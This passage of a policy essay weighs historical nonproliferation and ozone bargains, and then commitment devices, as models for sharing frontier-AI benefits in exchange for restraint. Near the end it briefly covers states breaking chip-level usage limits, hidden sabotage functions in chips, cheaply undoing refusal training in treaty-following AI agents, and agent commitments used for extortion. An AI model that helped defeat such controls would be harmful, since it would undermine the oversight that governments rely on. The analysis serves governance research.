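Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than 20 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power station. Miller leaves out research reactors, although India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in one. Training and a research reactor give a country lasting knowledge and perhaps some plutonium, whereas a modern power station gives it electricity only as long as somebody sells it fuel. The knowledge is closer to power-sharing, and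 a supplier cannot take it back from a country that cheats.

### Why members kept the deal

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes restrain governments in two ways. They make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, since foreign companies visit, inspectors check the facilities and intelligence agencies know which sites and scientists to watch. They also make sanctions more damaging. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Both effects make the compliance condition easier to meet.

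American officials understood this early. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council expected leadership in civilian nuclear technology to help the United States get other countries to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' programmes.

But a government determined to build a bomb can do without nuclear power. Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, starting in the late 1950s. Iraq, a member of the treaty, acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983, the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. These cases also make Miller's statistics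 harder to interpret. If governments planning a secret bomb avoid nuclear power, power stations would look harmless even if they restrained nobody.

The Agency's direct payments are too small to explain much of the restraint shown by its members. Its Technical Cooperation Fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Divided equally among about 150 recipients, that would be €600,000 each, while a large power station costs billions. Much of the money pays for cancer treatment, farming and safety. It may still reward cooperation at the margin, since countries at odds with the United States tend to receive more of it after making concessions on non-proliferation. But €600,000 a year would not persuade a government that badly wanted a nuclear weapon to forgo one. Access to the commercial market in reactors and fuel was worth far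 more, though members paid for what they bought there.

Sanctions threatened more than the nuclear industry. In an earlier article, from 2014, Miller argues that the United States made the threat credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Countries that depended on American trade or protection were then less likely to start weapons programmes. The countries that started them anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions seemed to fail whenever the United States imposed them, even though the threat had deterred other countries.

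Alliances are probably the most serious rival explanation. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never actively sought weapons. The United States or the Soviet Union protected at least half of them for much of that time, including Japan, both Germanys, Italy and Poland. These countries had less need of their own bomb, whether or not the Agency helped them. Protection cannot explain every case, since Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia belonged to neither bloc and seriously considered building weapons, but never took major steps towards doing so.

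These causes are hard to separate because the same government often supplied all of them. South Korea depended on the United States for reactors, trade and defence. Giving up its plans for a bomb in the 1970s protected all three, so nobody can say how much the reactors alone would have achieved. A country that trails in AI and already relies on the leader for its security might respond to access in the same way, but China does not depend on the United States for protection.

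### Where AI differs

Inspectors can measure fissile material. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and a practical warhead needs uranium enriched to at least 80 per cent. As the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains, the Agency has set thresholds for the amounts that matter, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If 25 kilograms are missing from a country's accounts, inspectors know something is wrong. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but counting them becomes less informative as training methods improve. Model weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

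A promise to share benefits is much less effective without this kind of checking. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also commits its members to exchange technology for peaceful purposes, but it has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light only through defectors.

Nuclear technology also has a clear boundary between civilian and weapons use. A country with a power station has to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel to make a bomb, and both are hard to justify economically for a small energy programme. It can give up these steps, buy its fuel abroad and still have all the electricity it wants. General-purpose AI has no such clear boundary, and users who accept a capability ceiling lose some of the civilian benefits too.

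Finally, the treaty preserved the lead that the nuclear-armed states already had. They kept their weapons, and their only promise to give them up was in Article VI. The United States and the Soviet Union went on deploying more long-range warheads for most of the next 20 years, and in 1991 they agreed on a limit of about 6,000 each. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that in general "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He therefore suggests letting a few states keep autonomous weapons, so that they have a reason to stop the technology spreading, and giving security guarantees to the rest. A restraint agreement on frontier AI would be harder to reach, because the leaders in AI would have to stop too.

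States also had less to gain from cheating on the Non-Proliferation Treaty than a developer would have from cheating on a frontier AI agreement, because the developer might overtake everyone. A state that secretly built a bomb after 1968 gained some protection and perhaps prestige, but it could not hope to overtake the United States or the Soviet Union.

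## What happened when governments paid others to stop?

Governments that paid others to give up a dangerous technology usually got some of what they paid for. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, Ukraine handed over about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, and Iran limited its uranium enrichment for more than three years. But North Korea and Iran later resumed their programmes, and Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders as part of the deal. The Montreal Protocol, under which richer countries pay poorer ones to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has lasted much better.

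### North Korea's frozen reactor

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, shut down a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle all four facilities. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. Both governments also promised to move towards normal relations. The deal ended a crisis that had begun 18 months earlier, when North Korea announced it would leave the treaty.

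A new international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), had to deliver the oil and the reactors. In *U.S./North Korean Agreement* (1997), the congressional auditor GAO estimated that the reactors would cost $4 billion, with South Korea and Japan paying most of it. By April 1997 those two countries had contributed about $38 million, only $9 million of it for surveys and other preparation.

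Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, shortly before the key nuclear parts were due to arrive. The CIA believed that the missing plutonium was enough for one or two bombs. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* explains that the Agency needed three to four years to check North Korea's account. If it had started at the last permitted moment, the reactors would have sat half-built for years. The United States therefore pressed for an early start, which the agreement did not require.

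The payments soon fell behind. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and American officials had to secure the money every year. *Senate Hearing 105-652* examined why KEDO was $47 million in debt and late with its oil. North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work on its closed plutonium plant. The first reactor was due in 2003, but KEDO did not pour the concrete for it until August 2002.

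Two months later, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which offered another way to build a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil deliveries in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. By April it had reportedly told American and Chinese officials that it possessed nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), it also claimed to have nearly finished extracting enough plutonium for five or six more.

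The part of the bargain that inspectors could check held for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003 without the freeze. His figure is a guess, but the freeze did keep three reactors from producing plutonium. North Korea cheated where nobody was inspecting, and the other side delivered so late that North Korea could accuse it of cheating too. The order of events does not prove the delays caused the enrichment programme.

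Some American officials also wanted the agreement to end. John Bolton, then responsible for arms control at the State Department, later called the intelligence about enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". The United States could have demanded an end to enrichment while keeping the plutonium freeze. When the agreement collapsed, North Korea still had the reactor's used fuel, which the United States had paid to seal in containers. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

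### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine inherited its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The long-range warheads on its territory outnumbered those of Britain, France and China combined. Russia had taken back the short-range warheads by mid-1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send Russia the long-range warheads, destroy its missiles and bombers, and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

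Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, describes what Ukraine received. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations to compensate for the uranium in the long-range warheads. It would also write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt for the uranium in the short-range ones. Ukraine owed Russia up to $2 billion for gas, and an American negotiator had pointed out that Russia was unlikely to collect it. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling the missiles and bombers. It also advanced Russia $60 million, because the Russian atomic ministry could not otherwise afford to start making the fuel.

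Russia and Ukraine exchanged fuel and warheads in parallel. In the first ten months, Russia had to supply fuel containing 100 tons of uranium, and Ukraine had to hand over at least 200 warheads. They later agreed on monthly schedules. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia dismantle the warheads to check that it did not reuse them. The Russian military considered this access nearly unprecedented.

Trains carried the warheads to Russia over about 27 months, at an average of roughly 70 a month. If one side had stopped delivering, the other could have stopped too and lost perhaps a month's worth of the exchange. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt threatened to delay the last shipment, but the governments settled it, and the final trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

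The security promises came in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain committed to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted a treaty with guarantees, but American officials refused because a guarantee implied a duty to fight. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that they meant only an assurance.

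Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum obliged the United States and Britain to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that neither country broke its promise. It adds that the United States, whose negotiators had implied it would help, gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid in about three years. But Ukraine had no way to demand that help, and it had handed over everything it could have withheld in response long before Russia broke its promise.

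The exchange of goods therefore succeeded, but the promise about the future failed. Pifer, who helped negotiate the memorandum, judged the process a success in 2011, when that was still a reasonable view of the whole bargain.

Ukraine might not have done better by refusing the deal. Soviet warheads were thought to have a short shelf life, and most of the factories that could maintain them were in Russia. Ukrainian officials looked into keeping some weapons and concluded that the country could not afford it. If Ukraine had tried, it might also have lost Western aid and faced an earlier war with Russia. The payment only had to be better than a poor alternative, so Ukraine is weak evidence about a state such as China that could continue its AI programme on its own.

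Still, other governments can see what happened. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025) reported that, thirty-one years after the memorandum, Ukraine's foreign minister said his country no longer trusted "empty pledges". Even whether the weapons were Ukraine's is now disputed. In Meduza's *Trump envoy claims nukes Ukraine gave up under Budapest Memorandum were ‘Russia’s’* (2025), an American presidential envoy denies that they ever belonged to Ukraine, and Pifer replies that Ukraine alone had custody of the warheads in storage. A state that gives up its frontier AI programme for a written security assurance would have to allow for a future government that questions whether it gave up anything.

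### Iran's sanctions relief

In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. The UN Security Council later imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran negotiated a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. In return, the other governments agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The payment was mostly the return of trade and money that the sanctions had cut off, so governments had to spend little of their own money.

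The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the nuclear deal's limits and reported that Iran was keeping them. The United States still withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration objected that the deal restricted the nuclear programme too little and did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Some critics also doubted that inspectors could find secret work. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but most large companies left for fear of losing access to American customers and banks.

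Iran kept complying for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed the limits as the sanctions tightened. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what a normal power station needs. Inspections continued on a reduced scale, and the other parties formally kept the deal in force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In September Britain, France and Germany had the UN sanctions restored under a clause that let them do so without a new vote. In October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the deal.

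Verification worked in the Iran deal, but the sanctions relief did not last. The United States gave up little by lifting sanctions and could easily reimpose them. The deal had a procedure for punishing Iran if it cheated, but nothing comparable to deter the United States from leaving. Iran had kept enough equipment to resume enrichment, so unlike Ukraine it could retaliate. That threat did not stop the United States from withdrawing, and when Iran carried it out, it suffered more sanctions and eventually air strikes. Stafford and Trager's model of shared technology requires leaving the weaker side a way to resume, but this protects a bargain only if the stronger side fears the consequences.

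### Paying to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to cut their production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Ozone loss lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Developing countries had more time but had to reach the same final limits.

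Since a 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, developed countries have covered developing countries' costs of complying through the Multilateral Fund. The budgets the Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion, but this counts some money twice because unspent funds carry over into later budgets. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the amount allocated to developing countries by June 2026 at $4.5 billion. That total, for thirty-five years of payments, is less than a tenth of the investment that Alibaba's chief executive announced for superintelligence.

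The Fund pays for specific projects, such as new factory equipment or training for customs officers, after its executive committee approves each one. According to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), the committee approved 286 projects in 101 countries that year for $138 million, or about $1.4 million per country. The budget rose from $540 million in the previous three years to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, as countries also began to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals but warm the climate. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, says the parties will negotiate the next budget in November 2026.

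Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade, and scientists can check the overall result by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 such measurements revealed unexpected emissions of one CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Smugglers have also sold banned chemicals. But every country in the United Nations has joined the protocol, almost all production of CFCs has ended, and the ozone layer is recovering.

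### Why the payments needed a trade ban

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why this treaty worked when many others did not. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he concludes that side payments can help countries agree on who should do what, but that payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation an agreement can sustain when the countries must enforce it themselves. Paying poor countries to cut their emissions replaces one problem with another, because each rich country would like the others to pay.

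The protocol also bans trade between members and non-members in the restricted chemicals and in products that contain them. A country that stays out can still make CFCs but can't sell them to members. India first resisted joining because it planned to make and use more CFCs. It joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes.

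An invented example shows how a trade ban and a payment work together. Suppose joining costs a country 6 in new equipment, while staying out costs it up to 10 in lost trade, in proportion to members' share of the world market. With the trade ban alone, the country should join once members have 60 per cent of the market. A payment of 4 without a ban is never enough. With both, the country should join once members have 20 per cent. Each new member also makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so membership can grow quickly after a slow start.

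A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe, because a trade ban hurts both sides. Here, treaty members had their own reason to impose one. If they closed their CFC factories but kept trading freely, production could move to countries outside the treaty, and the members would have borne the cost for nothing. Barrett calls this leakage and argues that it made the threat credible. As of 2008, members had never had to impose the ban.

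The payments made the ban fair as well as more effective. Some poor countries had little interest in protecting the ozone layer, and threatening them without covering their costs would have looked like coercion. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that harsh trade restrictions in support of a treaty that others consider unfair could start a trade war.

Barrett also argues that a penalty large enough to keep countries from leaving a treaty can also be enough to deter cheating, provided members apply it to cheats. The most tempting way to cheat is to behave exactly like a non-member, so a penalty that prevents this will also prevent smaller breaches. When Russia threatened in the 1990s not to comply, the other parties hinted at restricting its trade, and Russia backed down.

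This reasoning covers only part of the AI problem, because a secret defector from an AI agreement has much more to gain than refrigerant sales. In the earlier invented example, undetected cheating brought an extra 42 units, and losing ordinary trade might not outweigh that gain. Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because deterring cheats then takes penalties so severe that nobody believes they would be imposed.

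Barrett acknowledges that the ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. The harm was serious and affected every country, and replacing the chemicals cost fairly little. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A company that stops training frontier models has no equally profitable substitute to sell. It could sell more use of its existing models, but it could have done that while training new ones too.

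Leakage may have a closer parallel in AI. If members of a restraint agreement stop training stronger models, researchers, investors and chips may move to countries that have not joined. Members would then have a selfish reason to refuse chips to those countries, which makes their threat to do so more believable. But chipmakers would lose sales, and governments would have to accept that. The American government's decision to let Nvidia resume some sales to China suggests how strong the pressure to allow sales can be.

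### Would payments invite more programmes?

If governments pay others to stop, someone may start a programme in order to be paid. Economists call this moral hazard, a term that also covers people taking more risks because they are protected against losses. Suppose a weapons programme costs $3 billion to start, and a state could be paid $10 billion to stop. Starting one is worthwhile if the chance of being paid is above 30 per cent. If a state that tries and fails to get paid also faces sanctions that cost it $5 billion, the chance has to be above about 53 per cent. Governments known for paying therefore encourage new programmes, though they can discourage them by also becoming known for punishing states whose programmes nobody buys out.

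A state can also exaggerate how much it would need to be paid to give up a programme it already has. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* considers how to design payments when only the recipient knows what compliance will cost. If one country would stop for $2 billion and another for $8 billion, but the payer cannot tell which is which, it must offer each $8 billion to be sure both accept, and so pays $16 billion instead of $10 billion.

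The histories of the three nuclear programmes give little sign that governments started them in order to be paid to stop. Ukraine inherited its weapons. North Korea was already producing plutonium before anyone offered it reactors. Iran's secret work began in the late 1990s, after North Korea had got its deal, so Iran could have learned from it. But a government that wants to be paid to stop a programme has to let others know the programme exists, and Iran hid its own until opponents exposed it. North Korea hid its enrichment too. Sanctions relief is also a poor reason to start a programme, since a state with no programme would not have faced the sanctions.

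There is better evidence that payments can lead governments to ask for more in return for giving up a programme they already have. Pifer thinks that some Ukrainians may have come to value their country's warheads more as a bargaining chip because the United States at first showed little interest in anything else. Russia insisted on keeping its write-off of Ukraine's debt private because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for similar compensation. North Korea was paid twice for much the same restraint. Manyin and Nikitin (2009) report in *Assistance to North Korea* that the United States and other countries resumed fuel oil shipments in 2007 in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium facilities and steps to disable them. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device the year before.

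The clearest warning comes from a climate scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, which let factories in developing countries earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. The high credit price gave factories a reason to make more refrigerant so that they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. Phasing out these emissions directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

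The Multilateral Fund largely avoids this problem by paying the cost of complying rather than what the restraint is worth to others. A country gains little by building a CFC factory if it can expect at most the cost of converting it. This method only partly suits an AI laggard. The payer could cover the cost of converting a training centre to run only existing models, but a laggard that thinks it might win would also want compensation for giving up that chance. Nobody can check the value of that chance from an invoice, and the laggard could raise its price by buying more chips before the talks began.

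### What separated success from failure

Some part of each of the four bargains held, so it makes more sense to compare the parts than to sort the cases into successes and failures.

| Bargain | When payment came | What the recipient could do if payment stopped | What leaving cost the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: freeze for oil and reactors | Oil each year; reactors many years later | Restart the reactor and use the stored fuel | A renewed weapons programme, but relief from a rising bill |
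| Ukraine: warheads for fuel and debt relief | Alongside the warheads | Stop sending warheads | The remaining warheads |
| Ukraine: warheads for security assurances | Indefinitely, after the last warhead | Very little | For Russia, no loss of anything Ukraine had promised to supply |
| Iran: limits for sanctions relief | Early, but reversible | Resume enrichment | For the United States, little at first |
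| Montreal: conversion for project funding | Project by project | Delay conversion, though trade limits still applied | Loss of cooperation on a problem that harmed it too |

The parts of these deals that lasted gave both sides something to lose for as long as they ran. Russia could not get the next trainload of warheads without sending fuel, and a country that left the Montreal Protocol would have lost both trade and funding. Where one side had already received what it wanted, or could leave without losing much, its promise depended on goodwill. Verification helped to keep recipients to the bargain but did much less to keep payers to it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying.

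Four cases can support this explanation only weakly. The Montreal Protocol differs from the other three in almost every respect: it had many members, cheap substitutes, a trade ban and no military rivalry. Any of these differences might account for its success. A researcher might compare one success and three failures on ten yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the outcome and each as likely to be present as absent. The chance that at least one feature would distinguish the success from all three failures is about 74 per cent.

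These cases are also famous, and others might support different conclusions. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory with much less bargaining than Ukraine, and Russia has not invaded either. This suggests that promises to be kept after disarmament can last when nobody has much reason to break them. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and its government fell in 2011 after NATO air strikes, which fits the view that such promises are unreliable.

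The four cases show that payments can buy restraint. Even the Agreed Framework delayed North Korea's plutonium programme by years. But none of the recipients was giving up a chance at a decisive advantage, so the cases cannot show that a well-timed payment would restrain a state or company that expects to win one.

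## What could make a promise to share the benefits hold?

A promise to share the benefits of AI can hold if breaking it would leave the side that made it worse off than keeping it. Several devices can make breaking the promise more damaging to that side while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. If one side suddenly became far stronger than everyone else, most of these devices would stop working, and the recipient could count on little beyond what it already had.

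In this bargain, the recipient promises to keep holding back after it receives payment, and the provider promises to keep sharing after it no longer needs the recipient's restraint. Securing one promise can weaken the other. A lump sum on the first day leaves the recipient with no further payment to lose by cheating, while a lump sum on the last day gives it no assurance that it will be paid.

### Instalments, deposits and shares

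Suppose a laggard agrees to pause for two years in return for benefits worth 96 units, which the leader delivers at 4 units a month. If the laggard resumes its programme, it loses all later deliveries, and if the leader stops delivering, it gets at most one month of restraint without providing benefits in return. Russia traded fuel for Ukraine's warheads in much this way.

Small steps work only if each one is also reversible. The laggard can restart its programme but cannot recover the month it lost, and that loss matters more the faster the leader's lead grows. Instalments also give the laggard less reason to comply near the end, since once it has received 92 of the 96, it has only 4 left to lose.

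With an escrow, the leader would deposit all 96 with a third party at the start. The third party would release 4 a month while inspectors found no breach, return the rest to the leader if the laggard cheated, and give the rest to the laggard if the leader did. This can bind both sides, because neither controls the money. But the deposit also shrinks over time. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about promises to respect sovereignty, points out that a leader could wait until it had its assets back and then break its word. A promise to share has the same problem. One remedy is to hold the deposit until a fixed time after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give its rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

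In the paper's model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominating others. If domination is worth 80 to the leader and it would forfeit a deposit of 30, an aggressive leader can sign, break the agreement and still come out 50 ahead. A peaceful leader would sign too, so a rival learns very little from the signature. Money the leader has already spent, perhaps on a joint laboratory, doesn't help, because the leader cannot get it back by keeping the agreement.

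A leader has less to gain from refusing to share than from dominating the laggard. If sharing would leave the leader worse off by 20 in total, the threat of losing a deposit of 30 is enough to make it share, provided it does not want to take everything. Escrow therefore protects the laggard better against a leader that only wants to avoid sharing than against one that wants to dominate.

The leader could also give the laggard shares in its AI companies at the outset. The laggard would own part of the profits instead of being a creditor. If it can sell the shares, it can pass the risk of a broken promise to the buyer, and the price will show how far investors trust the leader. Pension funds in the leader's country might hold the same shares and object if the government confiscated the profits.

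But a government can single out one owner. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves while other countries went on using theirs. Shares also don't stop the laggard from breaking its own promise once it has them. The leader could transfer them in stages, say a twentieth every three months, but then the laggard would again depend on the leader to keep its word.

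### Hostages and the power to restart

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that ancient enemies exchanged hostages to keep the peace. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business, where a company can make its promise believable by giving its partner control of something it would hate to lose. For AI, the hostage might be a data centre. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many of its chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely, because the United States could keep using them.

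A good hostage is valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder, who might otherwise invent an excuse to keep it. Frontier chips make poor hostages because almost any host would like to have them. Chips that stopped working when seized would be better, because the host could still hurt the leader by taking them but would not gain usable chips.

The location of the chips also determines which country can use them to hold the United States to its promise. American chips in the Emirates give the Emirates some leverage, but they do little for China. To reassure China, the United States would have to put chips there, contrary to its own export controls, or in a country that would act on China's behalf. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, so the United States would have to place many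 more chips abroad before losing them hurt. If the leader's compute doubled every year, losing a fifth of it would set the leader back about four months, and losing half, a year.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could become dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. That is an advantage for a leader that wants others to believe its promise, because chips it could quickly ship home would do little to guarantee it. But data centres abroad can also be damaged when nobody has broken the agreement. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, describes how Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

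A laggard can also protect itself by pausing its programme without dismantling it. Iran kept this option and Ukraine did not. The threat to restart works only if the laggard could become a serious competitor before the leader gets out of reach. If the laggard would need six months and the leader two years, the leader has a reason to keep sharing. If the leader needs only four months, the threat gives it no reason to share. The laggard could also use the means to restart to cheat, so keeping them makes the leader's promise more credible but the laggard's less so.

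### Automatic penalties and ratified treaties

Governments often hesitate to punish a breach, so an agreement can make the penalty automatic unless they act to stop it. Under the Iran nuclear deal, once a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them.

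*Demonstrating Restraint* treats this as a partial precedent for a switch that would cut the power to a country's military data centres if it launched a first strike. In a benefit-sharing agreement, a missed payment could suspend the licences that the leader's chips need to run. But the more such a switch would destroy, the more an enemy could gain by faking a breach. An override would reduce that danger, but a powerful leader could try to capture it.

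Ratification is a weaker device that mainly constrains a country's own later governments. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which makes it harder to abandon than an executive agreement such as the Iran deal, but still not very hard. In 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. *Demonstrating Restraint* also doubts that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from the breach.

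The wording of a law can also become outdated. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack that AI systems carried out in a day.

### Chips and AI agents that bind their owners

Some recent proposals would build the commitment into the technology. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip, with an extra processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. Depending on the design, either the owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules.

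*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers how chips with such guarantees could secure a promise to share. The leader could send an encrypted model to chips in other countries, which would run it without revealing the weights. The recipients could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back. This would make the promise of access very reliable, but the leader could no longer cut off a country that cheated.

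The chips could also require a regularly renewed licence from each group of states. A laggard could then shut down much of the leader's compute if the leader stopped sharing, and the leader could do the same to a laggard that cheated. Or the chips could accept new rules only when all or most parties had signed them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes such multilateral commitments, which need several parties' consent, from those that one party can make alone. A leader could still leave by making unrestricted chips, but its rivals would have time to react while it built them.

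A government that openly broke a treaty might not need new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that such a government could have thousands of experts look for flaws, then disable the restrictions on all the chips it already has. States might also hide sabotage functions in the chips. Chinese officials expressed this kind of fear about the H20.

A secret flaw could be worse, because the state that found it could free its own chips and then refuse to sign any change that would free everyone else's. *International Security Applications* therefore expects agreements that only verify compliance to be more stable in most circumstances than agreements that enforce it through the chip, because each side can respond to a breach at once. The technology might also need "several years" of development, according to an estimate cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

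*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building the commitment into AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These agents would obey their government except when an instruction would violate a designated treaty, and they would reason about whether the treaty allowed an action before taking it. A government that came to depend on such agents to run its ministries and armed forces would struggle to make them stop a payment that the treaty required. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that this could make promises to share AI's future benefits nearly irrevocable. It could also protect foreign investors in AI companies, making ownership stakes safer.

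The proposal for treaty-following AI is at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define the broader concept of law-following AI partly as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology, which falls short of describing a working system. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the treaty-following proposal for assuming that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse.

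Even if the agents could do this reliably, their owner would still hold the weights and would need little money to undo the training that made them refuse. A rival would have to verify that nobody had altered the known agents, that there were no secret ones, and that agents which helped design their successors passed the restriction on.

Binding commitments can make threats credible as well as promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a state could commit its agents to retaliate unless it received a larger share of the benefits, and then truthfully say that it could not call them off.

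### If one side wins within months

Now suppose the leader's AI takes over most AI research. Four months later, the leader could defeat any other country's armed forces and produce more than the rest of the world combined. The leader has promised the laggard a share of the benefits for 20 years.

| Device | Promise it mainly secures | What the leader could do after winning | What would have to happen before |
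|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | The recipient's | Stop paying | The leader delivers most of the benefits |
| Escrow | Both | Write off the deposit or seize it | The third party pays out |
| Ownership stakes | The provider's | Confiscate them | The laggard sells its shares |
| Data centres abroad | The provider's | Do without them or retake them | The host shuts them down |
| Paused programme | The provider's | Ignore the restart | The laggard restarts at the first sign |
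| Automatic penalties | Both | Replace whatever the penalty disables | The penalty stops the leader's advance |
| Ratified treaty | The provider's | Withdraw or disregard it | Courts or legislators halt the project |
| Limits in chips | Both | Build chips without limits | The limits block the decisive training run |

Even if nobody steals a deposit, it becomes a weaker incentive as the economy grows. The Carnegie Endowment puts one year's spending on data centres by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of American output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a deposit of that size would be worth 0.2 per cent of output. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing assets that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The third party could also make theft harder by destroying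 the deposit as soon as the leader attacked, which would force the leader to strike two targets at once. A leader with overwhelming power might still manage it, or might not care about losing the deposit.

Everything in the last column depends on noticing the leader's advance in time. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual increase in computing. When the signs appeared, specified development would slow or stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting a network of national safety institutes pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. In the test case, inspectors who needed two months to confirm a warning sign would leave the other side two months to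 act, but if the advance took six weeks, their report would arrive after the leader had won.

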